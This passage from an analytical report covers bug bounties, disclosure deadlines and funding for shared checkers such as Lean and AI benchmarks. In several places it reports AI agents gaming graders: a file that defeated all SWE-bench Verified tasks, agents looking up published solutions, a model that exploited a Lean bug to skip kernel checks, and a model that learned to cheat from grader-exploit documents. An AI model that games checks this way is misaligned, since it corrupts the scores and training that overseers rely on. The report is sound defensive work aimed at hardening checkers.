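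The gap determines how large the bounty must be. A would-be thief who has found a bug in one head can report it for a certain payment, or keep quiet and look for an attack that fools every head. Keeping quiet is risky because an honest hunter may report a bug first, which stops the contract. Let r be the speed at which all the honest hunters together find bugs, divided by the thief's speed. The thief's chance of finding a full attack before they report anything is 1 / (r × gap + 1), so honest reporting pays better if

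bounty > money in the contract / (r × gap + 1).

The table shows the smallest bounty that would satisfy this condition for a contract holding $1 million.

| Exploit gap | Thief as fast as all the honest hunters | Thief ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | $13,200 | $117,600 |
| 4,400 | $227 | $2,270 |

The condition depends on honest hunters taking part. If none do, r is 0 and the bounty has to match the whole $1 million. Also, a thief who finds a full attack straight away will steal the money whatever the bounty is. Breidenbach and colleagues judged that Hydra would probably have prevented six of nine past contract failures, including the $150 million theft from The DAO, an investment fund. It would have been at best a partial defence in the two largest, which affected $300 million and $180 million.

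The calculation also fails if the thief can see other people's claims and file first. On a blockchain, anyone can watch for new claims and pay a higher fee to have their own processed sooner. The thief can then keep looking for a full attack at no risk and claim the bounty only when somebody else tries to. Breidenbach and colleagues propose disguising each claim as an ordinary payment, with a deposit that the claimant recovers later. A thief who can't see the claims would have to file new ones continuously, with a deposit for each. They calculate that a $278 deposit makes this unprofitable for a $100,000 bounty contested over a week.

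A theorem market could use Hydra with several Lean kernels as heads, but the gap would probably be smaller than for contracts. Two faulty contracts often give different wrong answers, which still stops the payment. A kernel can fail on a false proof only by accepting it, so kernels that fail together always agree. Two kernels accepted Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, each because of a different bug. The formula also assumes that attackers find a full attack by chance, but someone with a bug in one kernel can deliberately build on it. Organisers would have to exclude the harmless corner cases on which sound kernels differ, or they would pay for those too.

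Running several heads costs more than running one. *SMACS* (2020), a system for controlling access to contracts, avoids the extra blockchain fees by running the heads on a separate test network. For a proof checker, the extra computing costs little compared with a large prize.

### The flood of AI-written reports

A bounty can work much less well when reports come to take little effort to write, as happened with curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. Starting in April 2019, curl's bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. More than 15% of reports used to be valid, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent in AI-written accounts of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

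The number of reports fell in February, when curl also switched to a different reporting site. In March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. Far more of them were good, and Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%. When someone asked what curl had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The money may have attracted some of the earlier nonsense, but other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no similar rise in reports.

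Accurate reports bring a different problem because each takes hours or days to assess, and better ones take longer, according to Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). In late October curl received about ten new reports a day for a while, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Many describe combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. Curl now asks people to file these in public so that more volunteers can share the work.

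The curl project also receives vulnerability reports without offering a bounty. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a free scanning service from Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email in November, 44 of them low-severity. A well-known project may therefore have little need to pay people to search, but the owner of an obscure benchmark can't count on the same attention.

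The code-hosting company GitHub (2026) kept its bounty but split it in two on July 27. Anyone can enter the public part, while researchers with a good record get higher pay and faster replies in a private one.

| Severity | Public reward | Private reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public bug bounty rewards are now at most half what they were, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers qualify for the private bounty with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. A newcomer may send up to four reports while building a record.

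The prospect of better pay gives newcomers a reason to send only careful work, and the risk of losing it gives established researchers the same reason. The split also has a weakness, because a newcomer who finds a critical flaw could ask a member of the private group to report it and share the $30,000. Both would be better off than if the newcomer claimed the $10,000 public reward.

Google first tried stricter entry rules. In March it stopped accepting AI-generated reports for its open-source bounty and began requiring better evidence, such as a reproduction in its testing service OSS-Fuzz, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Google still had to freeze the bounty for product flaws in October. It has promised an update in early 2027, Markovic reports.

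Help Net Security reports that Google has since quadrupled the base pay in its Chrome browser bounty. Google may be able to afford this because Chrome exploits are easier to confirm. SecurityWeek describes plans for special versions of the browser in which researchers can demonstrate certain memory flaws.

### Deposits and other limits on entry

Cohen's remedy for speculative reports is a deposit of about $100, which the organisers return if the report is good. Let p be the chance that a report is valid, R the reward and D the deposit. Filing is worthwhile on average only if

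p × R > (1 − p) × D.

A small deposit deters wild guesses but not reports that are merely doubtful. With a 1% chance of success and a $5,000 reward, the expected reward is $50 and the expected loss is 0.99 × D, so a deposit above about $50.50 deters filing. Cohen's $100 deposit would deter reports with less than a 2% chance. To deter everything below 15%, roughly the share of curl's reports that used to be valid, the deposit would have to be about $880.

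The deposit also has to suit the reward. A $100 deposit on GitHub's $250 public reward for a low-severity flaw would deter anyone less than 29% sure of their finding, including many honest people who have found a real flaw.

Stenberg considered charging for reports but decided it was better to drop the bounty. International payments, refunds and complaints would create more work, and some people who had found real flaws would be unable or unwilling to pay. In an earlier post, *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg called a fee rather hostile for an open-source project. Deposits would also do little about curl's current problem, because people who reported valid but trivial flaws would expect their money back.

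Hunters also have to trust the organisers, who gain money from each report they reject if they keep the deposits. Sending forfeited deposits to a charity would remove that incentive. Organisers should return the deposit for an honest duplicate, because the hunter could not have known about the earlier report.

A checker bounty often needs no deposit, because a program can reject bad submissions for a few cents of computing time. A deposit makes more sense for claims that a person has to judge, such as a claim that a benchmark's theorem is easier than the one its authors intended. If an expert needs two hours at $100 an hour to judge such a claim, a $200 deposit would cover the cost of judging each one that fails.

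Limits on the number of reports can also deter some guesses without involving money. GitHub's newcomers have only four chances, and a guess uses up one of them. Apple has also capped reports per researcher, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Apple Caps Bug Bounty Program After AI Floods It With Fake Bugs*. These limits are weak if people can open new accounts freely, as Stenberg found with bans. The bounty platform Bugcrowd therefore requires an identity check after ten invalid reports and may suspend accounts that send ten in a row.

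### What to pay for

Paying per flaw is easy to understand, but it encourages hunters to split one discovery into many. At $100 per exploitable task, the finder of the nine-line file that defeated all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks could collect $50,000 for one trick. The owner could instead pay once for all exploits with the same cause.

A flat payment per class has the opposite fault. The owner would pay as much for a weak test in one task as for a flaw that exposes all 500, and the weak test is usually easier to find. The owner could instead pay more for classes that affect more tasks, or base the payment on the severity of the consequence, with an accepted proof of False near the top and a crash near the bottom. GitHub has replaced its payment ranges with one fixed amount per severity level, which leaves less to argue about but makes the choice of level more important.

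Paying for working fixes rewards people who reduce the maintainers' work. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards, spent 80% of its payouts on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them until it paused in 2026 (CSO Online, *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*, 2026). Google now directs open-source researchers to a separate scheme that pays for security improvements.

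Repairs still need review, and AI can mass-produce them too. Curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes, because so many AI-assisted ones were arriving. Stenberg says fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, so paying for repairs would not remove curl's main burden, assessment. A bad repair to a grader can make it reject honest work, as the load_inline patch to KernelBench did. A maintainer could pay half the reward when a repair passes a hidden set of correct solutions and the other half if nobody gets around it for three months.

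Paying entrants by rank fixes the total cost in advance, which suits a contest. It also makes them compete on whatever the ranking measures. In Huntr's *Spill the Toolbox*, entrants try to make a customer-service bot reveal its internal tools, and the shortest successful prompt wins. Once they have a working attack, the best way to climb the ranking is to shorten it, which reveals little about the bot's other weaknesses. Ranking entrants by how many distinct causes of failure they find would be more useful to someone repairing a grader. Under any ranking, entrants who fall far behind have little reason to continue.

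A retainer pays experts for their time, whether or not they find anything. In June, an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. The curl project had treated one of them as a confirmed vulnerability by the time of Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Retained experts have no reason to exaggerate a flaw to earn more, but they also have less reason to keep looking after finding the easy ones. With a retainer, the maintainers bear the risk that nothing is found, so they don't have to offer a prize large enough to persuade hunters to take that risk.

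### Duplicates, automation and planted flaws

AI tools make duplicate reports more common, because many people run similar models on the same code. Paying only the first reporter encourages speed over care. Some hunters also use automation to claim common types of flaw as soon as a bounty opens, before showing any harm, which Bugcrowd forbids.

Splitting the reward among everyone who reports the flaw before it is fixed is gentler, but it requires identity checks because people can file under several names to get a larger share. If one of two finders files under three names, that person gets three-quarters of the money instead of half.

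Hunters may also suspect that the maintainers call a report a duplicate to avoid paying. Before the bounty opens, the maintainers can publish a hash of their private list of known flaws. If they later reject a report because the flaw was on the list, they can show the list to an independent referee, who can confirm that it matches the hash.

Huntr's contest bans automated attacks, as Gray Swan's did. Such a ban would be a mistake for a checker that has to withstand AI optimizers, and it would be hard to enforce. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that AI played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months. If automated attacks overload the server, the organisers can publish a copy of the checker for hunters to attack on their own computers and limit only the final submissions.

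A bounty also gives contributors a reason to plant flaws. Someone who helps write a proof kernel could add a subtle bug and have a friend report it for $20,000. The simplest rule is to refuse payment to people who wrote or reviewed the faulty code, and to their close associates. The maintainers can't always identify those associates, so they could also pay less for flaws in code only a few weeks old. Planting a bug would then be slower and riskier, since someone else might find it first. Excluding every contributor would be too strict for a small kernel, because most of the people who understand it may have worked on it. The maintainers could pay those people through retainers instead.

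Organisers can also plant flaws openly. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes inserting artificial bugs to make bounties more effective. If a planted flaw raises a hunter's chance of success from 1% to 3%, the break-even prize for a $300 search falls from $30,000 to $10,000. Organisers should plant flaws only in a test copy, or the bounty would put real users at risk.

### Paying for false rejects

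Most bounties on checkers would pay only for false accepts, which pushes maintainers to make the checkers too strict. A patch that blocks an exploit saves them money, even if it also rejects good work. Paying for false rejects as well gives bounty hunters a reason to test each patch with unusual but correct solutions. One report of a false reject would have exposed the faulty KernelBench patch.

A false reject should normally earn a smaller reward than a false accept. Arunkumar and colleagues found that false rejects tend to do less damage in training, and a person whose correct proof is rejected can usually rewrite it. False rejects are also easy to produce in bulk. If a grader accepts "0.5" but not "1/2", a hunter could submit thousands of correct fractions.

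The organisers could pay once for each cause of wrongful rejection and require that the rejected work follow the published instructions. They also need independent confirmation that the work is correct. Other kernels can check a Lean proof, and a larger set of tests can check a program, although someone should still read the code in case those tests have the same flaw as the original ones.

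## When should an exploit be made public?

People who find a security flaw usually report it privately and give the maintainers a fixed time to repair it before they publish the details. These deadlines are getting shorter because AI helps attackers find the same flaw and work out an attack from the repair. Lean's developers have repaired flaws within hours, so flaws in a proof checker rarely need to stay secret for long. Secrecy is more useful for benchmarks and language model graders, where repairs are slower and a model might learn an exploit from the published account. In every case, somebody also has to recheck the work that the faulty version accepted.

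### Deadlines for repairs

Publishing an exploit immediately warns users but also shows attackers what to try. A finder who reports it privately and sets no deadline may wait years for the maintainers to fix it, because the fix takes work and nobody outside knows it is missing. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise between the two.

The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. From 2021 it gave software makers 90 days to repair a flaw. If they finished in time, the team waited up to 30 more days so that users could install the repair (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). In July 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) explained for Project Zero that one company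 may repair a component long before other companies pass the repair on to their customers. Google Project Zero's public list, *reporting transparency*, includes a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027, but gives no technical details.

There is good evidence that publication speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosure, and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. It estimated that publication makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. If a repair would otherwise take ten weeks on average, that would cut the wait to about four. The study measured the effect of actual publication, so a threat to publish should work as well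 only if vendors believe the finder will carry it out.

Releasing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the repaired program with the old one, see which lines changed, and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. WordPress, the website software, released a repair for a critical flaw on July 17, 2026. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that attackers were active within hours. According to the security company Securonix, people used AI to compare the two versions of WordPress and posted working exploits before most site owners had updated. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, protected its paying customers the day the repair came out, but users of the free version had to wait until August 16.

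### What AI changes

In November 2026 Project Zero decided its deadlines were too long. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that AI has made it more likely that several people, including criminals, will find the same flaw while it is still secret. Attackers can also turn a fix into an attack almost immediately, so the extra 30 days no longer protect anyone. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't keep negotiating with each maker over whether a flaw counts as fixed.

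Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days and will publish on a fixed date whether or not a fix exists, according to Owen (2026) in *What Project Zero's new disclosure clock means for you*. The deadline is still 90 days, but it will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Anthropic, whose models find many flaws in other people's software, is moving faster. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company cuts its deadline from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. The change takes effect in 2027, and the company's reason is again that others are now more likely to rediscover a flaw, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

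If attackers have a 5% chance of rediscovering a secret flaw in any month, they have about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of finding it within three months. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month chance rises to about 66%. A one-month deadline would reduce that to 30%.

But a shorter deadline helps only if the maintainers can meet it. OpenAI's October search of Linux found 948 flaws, and ten days after the search began, developers had repaired 61 of them. At that pace, about 765 would still have been open at publication if OpenAI had reported them all at once with a 30-day deadline. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, an article for the software company Red Hat, argues that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. Longer deadlines for overstretched maintainers would ease the pressure on them, but would also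 give attackers the most time to exploit the software with the fewest people repairing it.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

A leak in October 2026 tested how well secrecy works when many people have to share a secret. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, let a stranger take over a web server. An audit had found one of them in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it. The PHP Foundation said its security team could not agree on a repair because every option risked breaking other software (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Work on a repair stalled and restarted for months.

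On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported both flaws after using AI to develop working exploits. The foundation immediately made the repair its top priority, though the problem had been known privately for two years.

PHP's maintainers planned to publish the fix on October 22 and shared it in advance with close to 100 companies so that web hosts and software distributors could prepare. The table combines accounts from *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (ericlbarnes, 2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026), and *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026).

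| Date and time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 16 | Chainguard, a software distributor, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night with an AI model |
| October 17 | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on a decoy server run by Amazon |
| October 20 | An anonymous forum post and a video reveal that the flaws exist, and PHP brings the release forward by a day |
| October 21, about 02:00 | More exploit attempts reach Amazon's decoys |
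| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired copies of PHP |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the repair to everyone |

The forum post gave the flaws' official identifiers, which were supposed to stay secret until the release (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The person who posted it later said they had not known about the restrictions (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). Calif had published the video by mistake. Accidents like these are hard to avoid in a large group. If each of 100 companies independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

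Chainguard deliberately released the fix early, which gave anyone six hours to study it while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other companies had confirmed attacks by then. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that those companies had seen only failed probes. ericlbarnes objects that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because somebody is always probing.

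The attacks grew quickly once the repair was public. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that by October 28 attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. But the mass break-ins many people expected did not follow, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives much of the credit to coordinated disclosure, which got the repair to the largest web hosts before the public, but also thinks everyone was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

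On this evidence, giving the biggest hosts a private head start was worthwhile, but 71 days was too long to rely on secrecy. OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits had found the same flaws in audits of PHP, although some of these teams were working together. Whoever attacked Amazon's decoy on October 17 had either obtained the details or discovered the flaws independently. A 30-day deadline would have forced publication on September 10, and it is unclear whether PHP could have finished the repair by then.

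Partial disclosure can help attackers more than defenders. Lorenc says Chainguard needed only a hint that PHP had a problem, a basic prompt and one night to find it. Project Zero's early announcements, which also name the product, may give attackers the same kind of hint. Defenders gained less from the rumours about PHP, which Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, writes were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details. They also left out the measure that would have protected servers until the fix came out. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI has since used the PHP case to draw up a disclosure plan that lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

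### Why proof checkers can publish sooner

PHP runs on millions of servers, and Greig cites an estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched. A flaw in a proof checker exposes far fewer people. It does no harm until somebody relies on a false proof, and that person can recheck the proof with a patched checker at any time.

Early publication has caused no known harm to Lean so far. Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was public for three days before Gopinathan reported the underlying flaw and Lean's developers repaired it. According to de Moura, the exploit and a related case that Arthur Adjedj raised are now regression tests in the Lean Kernel Arena. Comparator's public website also began running nanoda by default, with daily updates, so that users would not depend on an outdated copy.

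When Trail of Bits published its "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, every stable version of Lean had the flaw it exploited, and the fix was available only in a test release. Publishing then was reasonable because the article also showed readers how to protect themselves by listing the axioms a theorem depends on.

Some checkers need more secrecy. If a proof checker releases money on a blockchain, a thief who reads about the flaw can act before the maintainers do, and the payment may be impossible to reverse. AI companies may be using a grader in a training run that lasts weeks, and they need time to stop the run or replace the grader. A learned grader may be impossible to repair completely, in which case a fixed deadline would mean publishing an exploit that still works.

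### When models can read about the exploit

The usual worry about publishing a software exploit is that criminals will read it. If the exploit is for a checker, the AI system being checked may also read it, either in its training data or through a web search. Kumar could not rule out that the model behind the Collatz proof had seen the report of nanoda's flaw. The report was only a few days old when Kumar published, so it is very unlikely to have been in the model's training data, and if the model did see it, it probably found it online.

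Both routes are plausible in general. Kouremetis caught agents looking up published solutions, and EleutherAI's small model became slightly better at cheating after training on documents about exploiting graders.

Repairing a checker stops a published exploit from working on the new version, but not on old copies. Researchers often keep using old versions of a benchmark to compare new scores with earlier ones. General methods can also work on other checkers after one is repaired. For example, a model that has read how to replace a test script can try the same idea on a grader that nobody has written about.

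Benchmark owners can add a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, to their files. AI developers can remove every document containing the string from their training data, and outsiders can test whether a model can reproduce it. Canaries depend on the developers' cooperation, and they fail when somebody describes the exploit in a blog post without copying the string. They also don't stop a model from finding the exploit through a web search, so whoever runs the benchmark has to block the relevant pages or cut off internet access.

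In Terminal Wrench, Bercovich and colleagues published thousands of successful hacks along with the agents' records, which gives anyone a list of exploitable tasks and a method for each. A model trained on the records might learn to cheat on those tasks and similar ones. But the agents had found the hacks from the task descriptions alone, so a strong model could find many of them without help. Benchmark owners need the examples to repair their tasks, and researchers need them to test monitors that detect cheating. People who rely on the scores also deserve to know how weak the tests are.

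Those benefits probably justify the release. A more careful release would keep most of them. Owners would receive the records first, researchers could download them on request, and every file would contain a canary. The public could immediately see the number of exploitable tasks and a few examples.

### Rechecking old verdicts

A soundness bug means that the old verdict on an earlier theorem is no longer enough evidence and somebody has to check the proof again, but it does not make the theorem false.

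The maintainers first work out which versions had the flaw and what a proof would need to contain to exploit it. This can show that most earlier proofs are unaffected. The Collatz exploit, for example, needed a metaprogram, so a mathematician who wrote ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the flaw by accident. The maintainers can also search public archives for definitions that fit the exploit's pattern.

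Anyone who still has a suspect proof can then run it through a repaired kernel. The proof file contains all the evidence, so the new verdict replaces the old one. Rechecking is quick for most projects but much harder for the longest AI-written proofs. If a proof fails, the theorem may still be true, and the author can look for another way to prove the affected step.

Benchmark scores are harder to recheck. If the owner kept the files that each agent produced, they can score them again with the repaired grader. If only the scores remain, someone has to rerun the models, some of which may no longer be available. The owner can at least publish a range. Suppose a model passed 60 of 89 tasks, and the owner now knows that 10 of those 60 are exploitable. The model passed between 50 and 60 tasks honestly, or 56% to 67%. New runs could narrow the range, but an agent might solve a task honestly in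 one run and cheat on it in another.

A false accept during training changes the model, and correcting the verdict later doesn't reverse that change. Developers can rescore a sample of saved answers to find out when the exploit first appeared and how much reward it earned. If it earned a lot, they can return to a copy of the model saved before the exploit appeared and retrain it with the repaired grader. Retraining is expensive, so AI companies should be told early about a flaw in a widely used grader.

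Maintainers of checkers with the same code or design should hear first, since their checkers may have the same flaw, as lean4lean did. The organisers of the Lean Kernel Arena could run each new exploit privately on every listed checker and warn the maintainers of those that fail before adding it to the public tests. Operators of services that run the flawed checker automatically should hear next, followed by authors whose published results depend on it. Maintainers of free software rarely know who all these people are, so they also need to publish a notice that lists the affected versions and explains how to recheck old work. A benchmark's owner should put the notice beside the affected scores.

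### How long to keep an attack private

Organisers have to choose a disclosure rule before a challenge opens, because entrants will want to know when they can write about their work.

| Rule | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the exploit with the repair, as a regression test | Proof checkers and shared grading code | Old copies remain vulnerable |
| Publish after a fixed delay | Contests and learned graders | The exploit may still work on that date |
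| Never publish the test set | Benchmarks whose answers a model could memorise | Outsiders cannot find wrong labels |

Publishing an exploit as a regression test lets every other developer of a similar checker run it the same day. Releasing the repair first and holding the test back for a few weeks would gain the maintainers little time, because attackers can now quickly reconstruct an exploit from a repair.

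Gray Swan required entrants in its 2025 contest on dangerous reasoning to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the event ended. Someone who broke a model on the first day had to wait 51 days. The rule stopped entrants from copying one another and gave developers some time to respond. But the delay ran from the end of the contest rather than from a repair, so the attacks might still have worked when it expired.

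Permanent secrecy makes more sense for test questions than for flaws. A flaw kept secret may also exist in other graders, whose owners never get the chance to repair it.

### Protection for testers

A tester who follows all these rules can still get into trouble. Anyone can attack a copy of Lean on their own computer without asking permission, but a learned grader often runs on a company's servers. Sending it hundreds of deceptive answers may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close the tester's account or sue. US law also makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring such charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and tricking a grader into passing a bad essay may not count as security research.

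*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared approach to reporting flaws in AI systems. Testers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. AI companies would accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not just security holes, and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A central system would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw. This system would be especially useful for learned graders, since a phrase that fools one language model may also fool others.

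Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne published a standard promise of legal protection for AI testing that companies can adopt. OpenAI's safety bounty covers more than ordinary security flaws, but Google's AI bounty still focuses on them. Each of these companies collects reports about its own products, so a tester who finds a flaw that several models share still has to contact each developer separately.

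Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that none protects people who use AI for security research. The bills regulate developers but may still affect testers. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. That duty gives developers a reason to block anyone who appears to be preparing an attack, which could include honest testers because their requests can look much the same as a criminal's.

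The organisers of a challenge can use its rules to give entrants some protection. They can authorise attacks on a named system, say what data entrants must leave alone, promise not to sue or ban anyone who complies, and set a date after which entrants may publish. The date matters as much as the permission. Under the non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty, for example, entrants may test the model but cannot warn anybody else about what they find.

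## Who pays for shared checkers and for the challenges that test them?

Until 2026, all publicly known donations to Lean's developers came from philanthropists. Companies that use Lean to check their own AI systems have since started donating too, and Amazon has made the largest donation so far. Money for repairing flaws is harder to find than money for discovering them. A shared fund that had paid open-source bounties since 2012 stopped accepting reports in 2026. A serious standing challenge for a shared checker might cost less than $1 million a year, but most of that would have to pay people to read reports and make repairs.

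### Why everyone waits for someone else to pay

Anyone can use Lean for free. A company that pays to harden Lean's kernel therefore protects its competitors too, whether or not they contribute. Economists call this shared benefit a public good.

Suppose flaws in a shared checker cost each of five AI companies $200,000 a year in spoiled training runs and withdrawn results, and $600,000 of maintenance would prevent all of it. Together the companies would save $1 million, but none of them would pay $600,000 to save itself $200,000. If they split the bill equally, each pays $120,000 and comes out $80,000 ahead. But a company that drops out saves its $120,000 and still gets the full benefit if the other four pay its share.

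The companies may also want different things from a checker. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) asked for an official tool for checking untrusted proofs after a DeepSeek model exploited a bug that let theorems skip checking by Lean's kernel. The only tools that then caught such tricks were two individuals' projects, which Lean's developers did not officially support. The developer of one of the two, SafeVerify, expected AI companies to pay for an official version. Chris Bailey, who wrote the nanoda kernel, doubted that one tool would suit them all. Rechecking a whole project is too slow for a training loop, and Bailey expected each company to put its own needs ahead of a common standard.

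Comparator, the official tool, was in use by January 2026, and the Lean FRO dates its launch to June, 13 months after Rute's request.

Finding flaws is easier to fund than repairing them because it brings more publicity. An AI company that finds hundreds of flaws in Linux shows how capable its model is, while a volunteer who repairs one of them gets a line in the project's change log. OpenAI's October search of Linux cost $1.2 million in model fees. The Internet Bug Bounty, which many software companies funded together, paid researchers a little over $1.5 million in 14 years.

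### Lean's donors

Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023. An FRO, or "focused research organization", is a non-profit team that builds one piece of scientific infrastructure in a fixed time. The team's parent organisation, Convergent Research, states in *Lean FRO* that the mission will last five years, which puts the end in mid-2028. The FRO will then disband and hand over to a permanent foundation like those behind Linux and the programming language Rust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

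| Donor | Date | Amount to the Lean FRO | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan Foundation | 2023 | $1,967,868 | Developing open-source proof software |
| Simons Foundation International | 2023 | $5 million | Helping to establish the FRO |
| Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets | July 2025 | $5 million | Making Lean easier to use and linking it to ordinary mathematical writing |
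| Harmonic, an AI company | February 2026 | $300,000 | Advancing formal reasoning and mathematical AI |
| Amazon | July 2026 | Not disclosed | Making proofs about software accessible to every developer |
| XTX Markets | September 2026 | Not disclosed | "Additional support" |

The figures come from the Sloan Foundation (2023), the Simons Foundation, Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* and Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. The Lean FRO lists the latest XTX gift without an amount. The Richard Merkin Foundation has also contributed. Amazon calls its gift the largest single donation in the FRO's history, so it presumably exceeds $5 million.

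The disclosed gifts add up to about $12.3 million, or $2.5 million a year over five years. The Lean FRO doesn't give an annual budget alongside its list of donors, but it had 20 engineers in June 2026. If each costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the team costs $4 million a year. The undisclosed gifts probably cover much of the difference, and the team was presumably smaller at first. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that without this money "it would be impossible to run".

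It isn't clear who will pay for Lean after 2028. Convergent Research's *About FROs* lists several possible futures for such organisations, including selling services, living off an endowment and licensing the work to a company. If an endowment pays out 5% a year, Lean would need one of $80 million to cover $4 million in annual costs.

No donor mentions hardening the kernel in its stated purposes. Donors often leave such choices to the recipient, and the Lean FRO does spend money on security. One of the eight headings in its plan for September 2026 to February 2027 is "Trust", which covers the new checking commands, further kernel repairs and support for outside kernels. The others include documentation, faster compilation and three AI projects. The FRO also decided not to build a debugger in this period because compiler engineers' time is scarce.

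### Work that rests on one person

De Moura is the FRO's chief architect and sits on its board, but Amazon employs him. The Simons Foundation's *Verified Collaboration* describes the FRO role as something he does "in his spare time". Amazon therefore supports Lean through his salary as well as a donation, and could affect Lean's development by assigning him other work.

Two of the four extra kernels that come with Lean are in personal repositories, nanoda in Bailey's and lean4lean in Mario Carneiro's. Carneiro has worked for years on a proof that lean4lean is correct. De Moura expects the proof within a few months and values it because lean4lean follows the official kernel's code closely.

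The other two kernels, con-leche and con-ron, depend on Joachim Breitner, who also started the Lean Kernel Arena. Breitner reviews Arthur Adjedj's changes to simplify the official kernel, then makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its proof. Breitner began the work that led to con-leche during a summer's leave, when he had no assignment and felt free to experiment.

No funder had planned for what would happen if Breitner left. A successor would have to learn how con-leche's proof works before they could safely change the kernel. A second paid maintainer would reduce that risk, but a donor would have little to show for the money until something went wrong.

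### More flaws than repairs

Lean's developers could fix the Collatz flaw within a day because the kernel is small and the FRO pays people to work on it. Many open-source projects have neither advantage.

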